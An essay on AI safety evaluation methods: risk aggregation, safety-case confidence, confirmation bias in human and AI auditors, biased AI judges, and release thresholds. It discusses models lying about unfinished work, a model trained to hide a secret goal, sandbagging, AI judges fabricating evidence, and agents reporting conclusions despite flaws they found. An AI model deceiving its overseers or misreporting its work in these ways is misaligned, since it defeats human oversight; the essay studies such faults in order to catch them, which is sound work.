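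When no single danger stands out, the number of dangers matters more. If a model has ten possible dangers and each has a 1% chance of being real, the chance that the model is unsafe is between 1% and 10%. It is close to 1% if the dangers always occur together and about 9.6% if they are independent. A developer could therefore meet a 1% limit for each danger and still have a model whose overall chance of being unsafe is well above 1%.

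Averaging the ten figures would also hide this. Evaluators who need to summarise a battery of tests in one number should estimate the chance that the model has at least one unacceptable danger, and show the result for each danger next to that estimate.

### Putting a confidence figure on a safety case

A safety case can organize these different kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that the model is safe enough for a stated use, and breaks it into smaller claims. Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Lee and colleagues list several kinds of evidence, including test results, findings about a model's internal mechanisms, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and field data. If the developer makes a separate claim for each danger, readers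 can see which claims have little evidence.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) split the step from evidence to claim in two. The measured claim states what the evidence is, for example that a model refused all 520 prompts in a test. The useful claim states what the evidence means, perhaps that the model will refuse similar requests in real use. The useful claim follows from the measured one only under further conditions, such as the test prompts resembling real requests, and the developer has to state and defend those conditions too.

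Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only after reviewers have checked whether the argument is logically sound and then looked for defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong. The probabilities express the reviewers' judgement of how much doubt remains, so 95% confidence in a claim doesn't mean that testing has found it to be true 95% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby previously combined these probabilities by multiplying the confidence in each smaller claim or, more cautiously, by adding up the doubts. If a main claim rests on ten smaller claims, each with 95% confidence, multiplying gives about 60% confidence in the main claim and adding the doubts gives 50%. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are almost always very low and hardly depend on how the argument works.

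Smaller claims can support a larger one in different ways. If the main claim requires all of them to be true, each one adds doubt. But if two of them are separate reasons to believe the same thing, the second should usually increase confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method therefore uses different formulas depending on how the claims are related and how much they depend on each other. It still relies on reviewers to judge those relationships correctly, so it can't correct the error if they treat overlapping tests as independent.

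Some critics object to putting numbers on safety cases at all. Bloomfield and Rushby report the concern that a figure can create a false sense of precision, and discuss counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway raised against earlier methods. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own method avoids those counterexamples, but accept that numbers can be dangerous. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how well the space shuttle's seals would work in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low.

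Words can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, where people disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. The critics give good reason to be careful about how exact a figure looks, but a developer who writes "low risk" instead of "3%" still has to decide whether the risk is low enough.

Littlewood and Wright had a related concern about Bayesian networks, the kind of probability model they used for their two-legged arguments. Even their very simplified model behaved in ways that surprised them, and they warned that people who looked only at its numerical output could easily trust results they wouldn't believe if they understood them.

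Kaur suggests another way to check a confidence figure. If we could calculate the most that each piece of evidence could contribute, we could reject any safety case that claimed more confidence than all its evidence could support. Kaur hasn't worked out how to combine these limits and isn't sure the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. Adding the limits together would make the combined limit too high when several tests share a bottleneck.

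A confidence figure may be most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the three-test example, a developer could report a 0.2% chance that the model is unsafe if the tests miss independently, and 2.6% if one unsafe model in ten can pass them all. If the acceptable limit were 1%, the decision would depend on which assumption was closer to the truth, so the developer would learn more from studying whether the tests miss the same unsafe models than from running a fourth similar test.

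## How an early hypothesis narrows what evaluators check

Several tests can miss the same fault because one person chose them all with the same guess in mind. Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Evaluators can show this bias by presuming that a model is safe, or by suspecting one fault and overlooking others.

The term covers mistakes that need different remedies. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model lies about unfinished code. She might test it only on coding tasks and never see how it reports on other work. She might read an ambiguous answer as a lie because she expects one. Or she might stop looking once she finds a clear lie, and miss another fault. Hiding the model's name from whoever grades the answers could make the grading fairer, but it wouldn't add the missing tasks or extend the search.

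Evaluators can miss misbehavior or see it where there is none. Peralice nearly dismissed real cheating as a bug in the grader, and the blue team in the sandbagging games mistook a benign model's ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

### Wason's number task

The best-known experiment on how people test their guesses comes from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

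Most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up in twos. A student who checks this guess with 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 hears "yes" each time, and more sets like these would never show her that she is wrong. To find out, she has to try a set that breaks her own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, and hear "yes". Hearing "no" to 6, 4, 2 wouldn't help, because her rule excludes that set too.

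Six students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and 15 of them had not tried a single set that contradicted the reasons they gave for their choices. Wason's ratio of contradictory sets to fitting ones averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 others. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing a rule, averaging eight compared with fewer than four for the others.

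After learning that their first rule was wrong, ten students found the right one on their second announcement, but nine announced at least two wrong rules. More than half the time, the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. One student, who gave up after 45 minutes, announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. When Wason rejected this, she announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which is the same rule reworded.

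Wason considered that the students might have made their first mistakes because they were used to number puzzles with only one sensible answer. That can't explain why nine of them were wrong again. He also pointed out that outside the laboratory, no authority tells people when their conclusions are wrong. An evaluator who wrongly approves a model may discover the mistake only when the model causes harm.

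### When it makes sense to check expected cases

The students who tried 8, 10, 12 were using what Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where the effect should appear if one's hypothesis is right. They weren't necessarily trying to protect their guess. Klayman and Ha argue that the strategy is often a good one, because if a case that should fit the guess doesn't, the guess is wrong. This never happened to Wason's students because he had chosen a rule broad enough to include almost every set their guesses allowed.

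Suppose that a student's guess is "numbers that go up in twos". Which tests can refute it depends on the true rule:

| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess refute it? | Can a set that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broader: any increasing numbers | No | Yes, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Overlapping: any three even numbers | Yes, such as 1, 3, 5 | Yes, such as 4, 6, 2 |
| Narrower: consecutive even numbers | Yes, such as 1, 3, 5 | No |

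A positive test strategy, which means checking cases expected to fit a guess, misleads people mainly when the truth is broader than their guess. If the truth is narrower, someone who tests only cases her guess rules out will never discover her mistake.

Positive tests are especially useful for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of conversations. An evaluator's hypothesis also picks out 1% of conversations, but only half of those show the fault. Testing one of the conversations it picks out has a 50% chance of proving the hypothesis wrong. Testing a random conversation from the other 99% has only about a 0.5% chance, because the remaining faulty conversations are spread among them. An evaluator who avoided the conversations her hypothesis picks out would therefore waste most of her tests.

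Suppose evaluators catch an AI model claiming to have run a program's tests when it hadn't. They guess that it lies about test results whenever it writes code. If it really lies only when the tests take too long to finish, they will learn from a few more coding tasks that their guess is too broad, because the model will report honestly when the tests are quick. But if it overstates any work it hasn't finished, every coding task will seem to confirm their guess. The developer may then train the model to report honestly on code, get clean results on the coding evaluations, and release a model that still claims to have read documents it never opened.

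More coding tests can't reveal this problem. Suppose the evaluators think it equally likely that the model lies only about code and that it lies about unfinished work of any kind. If both explanations predict the same results on coding tasks, another thousand coding tests will leave the estimate at 50%. Now suppose a model with the broader fault would misreport 20% of unfinished research tasks. A single false report on one of these tasks would rule out the narrower explanation. If the model reports honestly on ten of them, the likelihood ratio is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and the estimated probability of the broader fault drops to about 10%.

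Those ten tests still wouldn't show whether the model has an unrelated fault, such as using other people's passwords. The evaluators would have to look for that separately, even though they already have a serious problem to investigate.

A presumption of safety works differently because the guess "this model behaves well everywhere" covers every situation, and any real failure refutes it. Evaluators miss the truth by choosing easy cases or explaining failures away, not merely by testing cases that fit the guess. Developers have commercial reasons to hope for a safe verdict, but people can make these mistakes without that motive.

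### Testers, radiologists and people who check AI answers

In a 1994 paper, "Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective", Barbee Teasley and colleagues reported that software testers favoured inputs a program was meant to handle over invalid or unusual ones. In related work, the same group found that experience and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. A good specification helps because it lists the unusual cases. AI evaluators have no full specification, so they must think of more of those cases themselves.

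Radiologists can miss a second problem after finding the first, an effect they call satisfaction of search. In a 1990 experiment, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues asked radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an artificial lung nodule. When the nodule was present, the radiologists were worse at detecting the real abnormalities elsewhere in the image. Later studies found that radiologists often kept looking after finding the first abnormality and still missed the second. If evaluators are similar, requiring them to spend more time on a model after finding a fault may not be enough. A second evaluator who doesn't know about the first finding might do better.

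People can also anchor on an answer someone else gives them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how well people can check an AI model on subjects they don't know. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. They guessed first, then questioned a language model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

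Anyone who had accepted all the model's answers would have beaten the average participant, so trusting it was reasonable. But a human check is useful only if it catches the model's mistakes. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds participants gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants were somewhat sceptical of its mistakes, but many were still persuaded.

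In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They became more confident in the model's answer after doing the research, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received research questions that the same model had written to help people check its answer. That group answered 73% of the original questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others. The participants were not safety experts, and nobody has shown that professional evaluators respond the same way. But the results give a reason to doubt that evaluators can check a model's account of itself just by asking it for more information.

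### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years before the accident. The review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that they treated the safety case largely as paperwork to document this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

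Thirty years of flying was evidence that the aircraft was safe, and the safety case was supposed to add to that evidence. If the people who prepared it used the flying record to decide which hazards deserved attention, the finished document gave little further reason to believe the aircraft was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is like its safe predecessors and then testing only enough to complete the report.

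We can't tell from the accident how much of the failure was due to confirmation bias. The review also lists incompetence, poor management and cost-cutting as causes, and any of these could have produced a bad safety case on its own.

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" (2011) that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe. One reply is that a good safety case already includes a search for objections, as Bloomfield and Rushby require when they ask reviewers to look for defeaters. This answers part of Leveson's criticism, but the people who wrote the argument may be badly placed to think of the objections. After Google DeepMind published its safety case on scheming, outside reviewers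 found several weak premises in it.

Trying to prove that a system is dangerous also has a weakness, because a failed attempt is informative only if the search was sensitive enough to find the danger in an unsafe system.

### AI models that test and grade other models

Developers use AI agents to run and grade tests because people can't read everything a model produces. An agent can check many more cases than a person, but it may choose them just as narrowly.

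In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a version of Wason's task. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before answering, making 11 set-ups. Each set-up played 80 games with a variety of rules. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they followed the hidden rule.

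In all 11 set-ups, the models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. The ratio of tests that didn't fit the guess to tests that did ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and set-ups with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. But the ratio only partly explains success. When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B, its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, yet its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. The other two models that ran in both modes showed the same pattern. More reasoning about each result can apparently make up for a narrower choice of tests.

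Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to pick a property of its last set and propose a set with the opposite property. In the other, they told it to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that belonged and one for those that didn't. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but their detailed results match those figures only for the six set-ups with reasoning. Across all 11 set-ups, the average rose from about 32% to 39%.

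| Average success rate | Ordinary prompt | Propose opposites | Look for two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The scoring was also generous, because a game counted as a success if the model stated the correct rule on any turn, even if it later abandoned that rule. An evaluator can't score an audit of a real model this way, because she doesn't know which of 45 guesses is right. The hidden rules were also generally broad, and counterexamples help most when rules are broad. The experiment is good evidence that prompts can change how some models search, but not that they would raise the share of faults found in an audit by 14 percentage points.

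In July 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents on something closer to an audit. It gave an investigator agent a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal states. Working alone, the agent found the goal in 13% of runs. One problem was that it fixated on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

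The improvement suggests that the early guesses varied, since pooling would not have helped if every run had settled on the same wrong idea. If runs failed independently and the pooling step recognised every correct answer, pooling four runs would succeed about 43% of the time and pooling 20 about 94%. So if Anthropic pooled many more than four runs, either the runs often failed together or the pooling step missed correct answers.

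Anthropic built two other agents that avoid some of this problem by doing less of the investigator's job. The first builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent doesn't have to guess what is wrong, but it relies on the researcher to suspect the right fault. The second holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying, and it found seven of ten implanted behaviours. It produces many suspicious transcripts that a person then has to read, and that person may have an early hypothesis of her own.

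All three results involve implanted faults, and Anthropic had used the hidden-goal game both to develop and to test the investigator, so 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar model. The investigator also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a human auditor.

An agent can also find the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, as Sheshadri and colleagues saw in AuditBench. Something similar happens in scientific research by agents. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 attempts by eight AI systems to carry out research projects from planning to final report. In 82.5% of the attempts, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In 60.8%, it left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

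These figures depend on an AI judge that checked for 45 kinds of failure and found about 16 per attempt. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the category that includes the 82.5% figure. None of the agents was evaluating another model's safety. If agents that do evaluate safety behaved the same way, developers could refuse to accept a report until it addressed every flaw the agent had recorded. That wouldn't help with what Fei and colleagues call frame-lock, in which an agent stays within a narrow set of explanations. If the agent never thinks of the right explanation, a checker reading its records would find no sign of the problem.

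### How a false note changes a verdict

A grader can get its early hypothesis from someone else. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four AI judges that decided whether another agent had completed a task. The judges could inspect files, query databases and run code instead of relying on the agent's account. Brown and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict, then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict.

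The false note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but failed the agent because the supposed expert had failed it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led judges to reverse about one correct verdict in ten.

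Brown and colleagues compared each changed verdict with the judge's original investigation and found three types of failure:

- Over-trust: the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or an extra requirement that supported the note.
- Under-investigation: the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

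Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7. The other two judges, both smaller open models, had a more even mixture. The Claude judges' verdicts changed slightly more often when they took more steps, so more investigation didn't protect them. Harder tasks may take more steps, so this doesn't show that investigation made the judges worse, but it does suggest that telling them to look harder would miss the main problem.

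In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6, a note claiming that a fault was present had much more influence than a note asking the judge to check for it. Confident claims had more influence than tentative ones, and claims from an expert had more than claims from another AI judge. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore ask the judge to check something without telling it what the first reviewer concluded.

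The notes led judges to reject good work more often than to accept bad work on four of the five sets of tasks. In a safety evaluation, that would produce more false alarms than missed faults. But on the fifth set, which involved fixing software bugs, false claims of success misled judges more. The tasks tested competence, not safety, so it isn't clear which error would be more common when a judge looks for dishonesty or sabotage. A note that the model had passed an earlier screening could lead evaluators to miss a fault, while a note that it was suspected of lying could lead them to spend time looking for a fault it didn't have.

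### Which remedies have evidence behind them

No published trial seems to have tested any of these remedies on real models awaiting release. Such a trial would be hard to run because nobody knows all the faults of a new model, so nobody can count how many the evaluators missed. The available evidence comes from puzzles, implanted faults and other fields.

Considering rival hypotheses has the most direct support. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues named the increasing sets "DAX" and all the others, which broke the rule, "MED". People became much better at finding the rule, although they tried even fewer sets that they expected to break the DAX rule. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and looked for examples of each, which still led them to the informative cases. So people may not need to learn to attack their own ideas if they have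 a second idea to test.

The two-rule prompt that Jhaveri and colleagues used is based on the same method. It helped in all six set-ups with reasoning but lowered the average across the five without, so developers shouldn't assume it will improve every AI auditor. Evaluators could apply the idea by writing down a broader, a narrower and an unrelated explanation for each suspected fault, then choosing tests for which those explanations predict different results. This should help them choose tests, but it can't supply an explanation that none of them has thought of.

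Using independent auditors in parallel may keep an early hypothesis from narrowing the search. Anthropic's increase from 13% to 42% is the largest gain in any of these studies, on a task that resembles a real audit. Three of the four human teams that had tried the same task earlier found the hidden goal, and the fourth had less access to the model. Parallel auditors have to start separately, because one who reads another's notes may adopt the same early guess. Copies of one AI model may also miss the same things, so developers could give them different tools or starting hypotheses, though Anthropic's result doesn't show how much that would help.

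Blinding hides information that could influence a judgement. The best evidence that it helps comes from medicine. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues published a review of clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same kind of outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. AI evaluators could similarly hide from graders which answers came from the new model, and mix in answers from models known to be safe or faulty.

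Blinding helps evaluators interpret results more fairly, but it doesn't widen the range of tests they choose. In the blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues, for example, the auditor still knew what kind of fault he was looking for.

Telling a judge to ignore outside opinions works less reliably than hiding them. Brown and colleagues tried four protections on Sonnet 4.6, and none removed the effect of the note:

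| Protection | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that overturns unsupported "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning helped most, but it also stopped the note from correcting many of the judge's mistakes. When the note contradicts the judge's original verdict, as it always did in this experiment, the warning does more good than harm if the judge would be right on its own more than about 58% of the time. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so a general warning might work less well. They also found that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation,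 so losing corrections is less serious than it looks.

Evaluators could keep some of the benefit by having the judge record a verdict before it sees any outside opinion. To change the verdict afterward, the judge would have to cite new evidence. Some forensic laboratories use a similar procedure to protect examiners from irrelevant information about a case. Brown and colleagues didn't test this procedure, and a judge could still meet the requirement by inventing evidence.

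Evaluators can also set their tests, scoring rules and main conclusions beforehand, so that they can't drop an awkward test or reinterpret a failure afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that flexible analysis produced some of the earlier successes.

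A fixed plan reflects its writers' assumptions, so it protects against a biased reading of the results better than against a narrow choice of tests. It could even narrow the choice further if evaluators felt unable to pursue a surprising result. They can avoid this by running all the planned tests, exploring freely as well, and reporting the two separately. Faults found during exploration still count, but a clean result from tests chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust.

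The evidence for appointing a reviewer to argue the opposite is mixed. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the planned tests found no overall benefit. The group that saw both arguments did noticeably better on questions where the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, and this group's stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

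People may also discount objections from someone whose job is to object. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that groups whose members genuinely disagreed looked for more balanced information than groups with an appointed devil's advocate. A developer would probably learn more from a reviewer who already doubts that the model is safe than from a colleague who has agreed to argue that it isn't.

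Either reviewer may become too intent on finding a fault. A developer could check for this by also giving the reviewer a model with no known problems, as a negative control, without saying which model is which.

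## Deciding when to stop testing

Evaluators can always run another test, so at some point somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough to act on. That decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on the test results. A 1% chance that a model is often rude may be tolerable, but the same chance that it would help someone make a biological weapon probably isn't, even if the evidence for both estimates is equally good.

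### The loss-ratio threshold

Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Let q be the probability, after testing, that the model is unsafe. If we count costs in needless delays, releasing the model has an expected cost of q × L. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − q, because the delay is needless only if the model is safe. Release is the cheaper choice when q × L is less than 1 − q, which rearranges to

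odds that the model is unsafe < 1/L

Kaur derives the same rule. If the loss ratio L is 100, the odds must be below 1 to 100, a probability below about 1%. The evaluator whose estimate fell from 20% to 4.8% after one clean result has odds of 1 to 20, so she shouldn't release the model. Release would make sense only if L were below 20.

The rule also determines how strong the evidence has to be. The likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1 divided by (L × the odds before the test). With even odds and L at 100, the limit is 0.01. Using Kaur's figures, an evaluator then needs a clean result on 915 prompts if the unacceptable harm rate is 1 in 100, or on 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Starting from a probability of 20% instead of even odds, the evaluator would need 639 or 64,373 prompts, respectively.

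Raising the loss ratio L from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 457 prompts at the first harm rate, because each clean prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the harm is ten times rarer, ten times as many prompts are needed. People who disagree about the loss ratio may therefore agree more closely on how much testing to do than people who disagree about how often the harm would occur.

These numbers are how many prompts a test with no failures would need to include, but they would make a poor pass mark. An acceptable model that fails on one prompt in 200 would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1% of the time. The sequential methods described below avoid this problem by allowing some failures.

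The rule compares releasing a model with holding it back, but the evaluator can also keep testing. Suppose L is 50 and she estimates a 4.8% chance that the model is unsafe. The expected loss is about 2.4 needless delays if she releases it now and about 0.95 if she holds it back. Suppose she can also run another independent test that every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones would pass. If she releases the model only after a pass, the expected loss falls to about 0.48, not counting the loss from running the test. The test is worth running if that loss is less than about half a needless delay.

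Repeating the same kind of test is pointless when even the best possible result couldn't change the decision. In the earlier example, where one in ten unsafe models passed every test of a certain kind, no number of clean results could bring the estimated chance that the model was unsafe below 2.4%. That is still too high for release when L is 100, so the evaluator should stop running those tests and instead look for a different kind of evidence, strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.

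### Who sets the loss ratio and the starting odds

A developer bears much of the cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If a company expected to bear all the cost of delay and 5% of the harm, its loss ratio would be 5 when society's was 100. It would then be willing to release a model with a 16% chance of being unsafe.

A developer loses more by delaying when it has competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing its training and evaluation put it at a disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and its main rival was days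 from a stock market listing. These pressures are a good reason to let someone other than the developer set L, though they don't show that money decided the matter. A public body that answers to the people who would suffer the harm has a better claim to set it.

Evaluators can report the likelihood ratio and leave the loss ratio and starting odds to whoever is responsible for the decision. Kaur's proposed reporting template has developers publish the two numbers behind their threshold.

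Critics can object that nobody knows these numbers. There is no market price for a pandemic, the cost of a delay depends on how long it lasts, and a new model has no large population of similar models from which to estimate its chance of being unsafe. All of this is true, but refusing to choose numbers doesn't make the decision independent of them. Anyone who weighs expected costs and releases a model at odds of 1 to 20 is treating L as below 20. A developer can show this openly, using the test that every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones would pass:

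| Chance of being unsafe before the test | After a clean result | Release makes sense only if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 95 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 20 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 5 |

If an unsafe release would be a thousand times worse than a delay, this result isn't enough to justify release on any of the three starting estimates. If it would be 50 times worse (L = 50), the answer depends on the starting estimate, and the developer should say so instead of presenting the decision as settled by the test.

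### Testing until the results look good

A stopping rule is the condition under which testing ends. The worst one is to stop when the results look good.

Suppose a model fails on average once in 100 prompts, and the developer tests it on 299. It will pass them all about 5% of the time. If the developer draws new prompts and tries again whenever the model fails, up to ten runs, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. If the developer then reported only the clean run, the test would appear to have a 5% chance of passing such a model, when the actual chance was about 40%. The same thing can happen when a developer tests ten snapshots of a model and releases the one that passes, if their results differ mainly by luck.

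The mistake is discarding the earlier runs. Each failed run would contain about three failures, and nobody who saw all the runs would think the model was safe. An evaluator who counts every trial can stop whenever she likes without changing the likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends only on what she observed.

Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that someone who checks data five times as it comes in, using a 5% error rate each time, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. With ten checks, the chance is about 19%.

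Sequential methods let evaluators check results as they arrive. In the best-known one, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses a limit set beforehand. If she is comparing harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, each clean answer multiplies the ratio by about 0.995 and each failure doubles it, so it takes about 138 clean answers to cancel out one failure. She recommends release if the ratio falls to 0.01, and can set an upper limit at which she recommends holding the model back.

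A model with the unacceptable harm rate has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the lower limit, however often the tester checks the results. Any record that reaches the limit is at least 100 times more probable from the acceptable model than from the unacceptable one. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 for the acceptable model, so they add up to at most 0.01 for the unacceptable one.

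The drawback is a longer test. Without an upper limit, a model that fails once in 200 prompts would take about 3,000 prompts on average to reach 0.01, compared with 915 for a model that never fails. For the harm that is a hundred times rarer, the average is about 300,000.

The guarantee holds only if the trials are independent, come from the same source and all count towards the result. A developer who drops an inconvenient test or changes the model halfway through testing loses the guarantee.

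### Retesting after a fix

Developers often change the model during testing. Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding on release. Testing is meant to lead to fixes, but a clean retest after a fix is weaker evidence of safety than a clean first result.

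Suppose a model fails a test for lying about unfinished work, and the developer trains it further. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the training removed the fault and a 50% chance that it only taught the model to answer honestly on questions like those in the test. She would give a new model only a 20% chance of having the fault. If a model with the superficial fix would pass the same test 90% of the time, a pass on the retest lowers her estimate of the chance that the fault remains from 50% to only about 47%.

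If she writes a test that the developer didn't use in making the fix, and it catches 80% of superficially fixed models, a clean result lowers her estimated probability of a superficial fix to about 17%. Clean results on three independent tests of that kind would bring it below 1%.

The clean retest of GPT-6.2 Astra on DNA screening evasion is a real example of the problem. SecureBio's test had caught an early variant that complied with its requests, but the test could still miss a model trained to refuse those requests and little else. How much the retest shows therefore depends on how OpenAI changed the model and whether SecureBio's requests resembled the training examples.

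Kaur wants independent bodies to keep test sets that developers can't see, which would help as long as those bodies don't reveal too much when a model fails. After a failure is fixed, evaluators also have to repeat the tests that the model passed earlier, since training that repairs one behaviour can damage another.

### When a result expires

A clean test result applies to a particular model with particular tools, safeguards and users. It stops being good evidence when any of these changes in a way that could make the harm being tested for more likely.

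Further training is the clearest case in which a model needs testing again. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that OpenAI found the new model easier to jailbreak (talk into breaking its rules) and adjusted which high-risk requests it refused. GPT-6 Astra's results on those tests hadn't carried over to its successor. The new model's results from before the adjustment would also need checking.

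The risks from small updates add up. Suppose a model has a 4.8% chance of being unsafe after testing, and each later update has a 1% chance of making a safe model unsafe. After ten updates without new tests, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 14%. A developer can decide how many updates to allow before retesting by working out when this estimate would cross the threshold.

New tools or new users can invalidate a test result even if the model stays the same, since new users may have different aims and skills. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. If that group caused no trouble, it would be weak evidence about what the public would do with the same version. If a test found that a model couldn't do something, that finding usually still holds when tools or users are only removed.

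Test results can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because attackers publish new methods. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models must update their report on a model when something materially undermines their reasons for calling its risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools or a serious incident. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

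### What the standards count as enough

Most current standards leave the decision to developers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that internal teams at the forum's member companies assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and that outsiders may add to either assessment. In the second stage, developers judge "whether the residual risk is acceptable for proceeding with further training or deployment". The report adds that what counts as acceptable depends on where the model will be used and what other risks exist. This standard is sensible, but nobody could use it to predict a developer's decision.

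| Standard | Who decides | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer | "Residual risk is acceptable", depending on context |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | Protections "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access" |
| EU code of practice | The developer, using criteria it has to set and justify | Risks "determined to be acceptable", with a safety margin |
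| White House accord | The companies | No level of risk or evidence among the reported pledges |

OpenAI has two bodies above the teams that do the work: an internal advisory group and a safety committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't commit the company to reviewing every decision.

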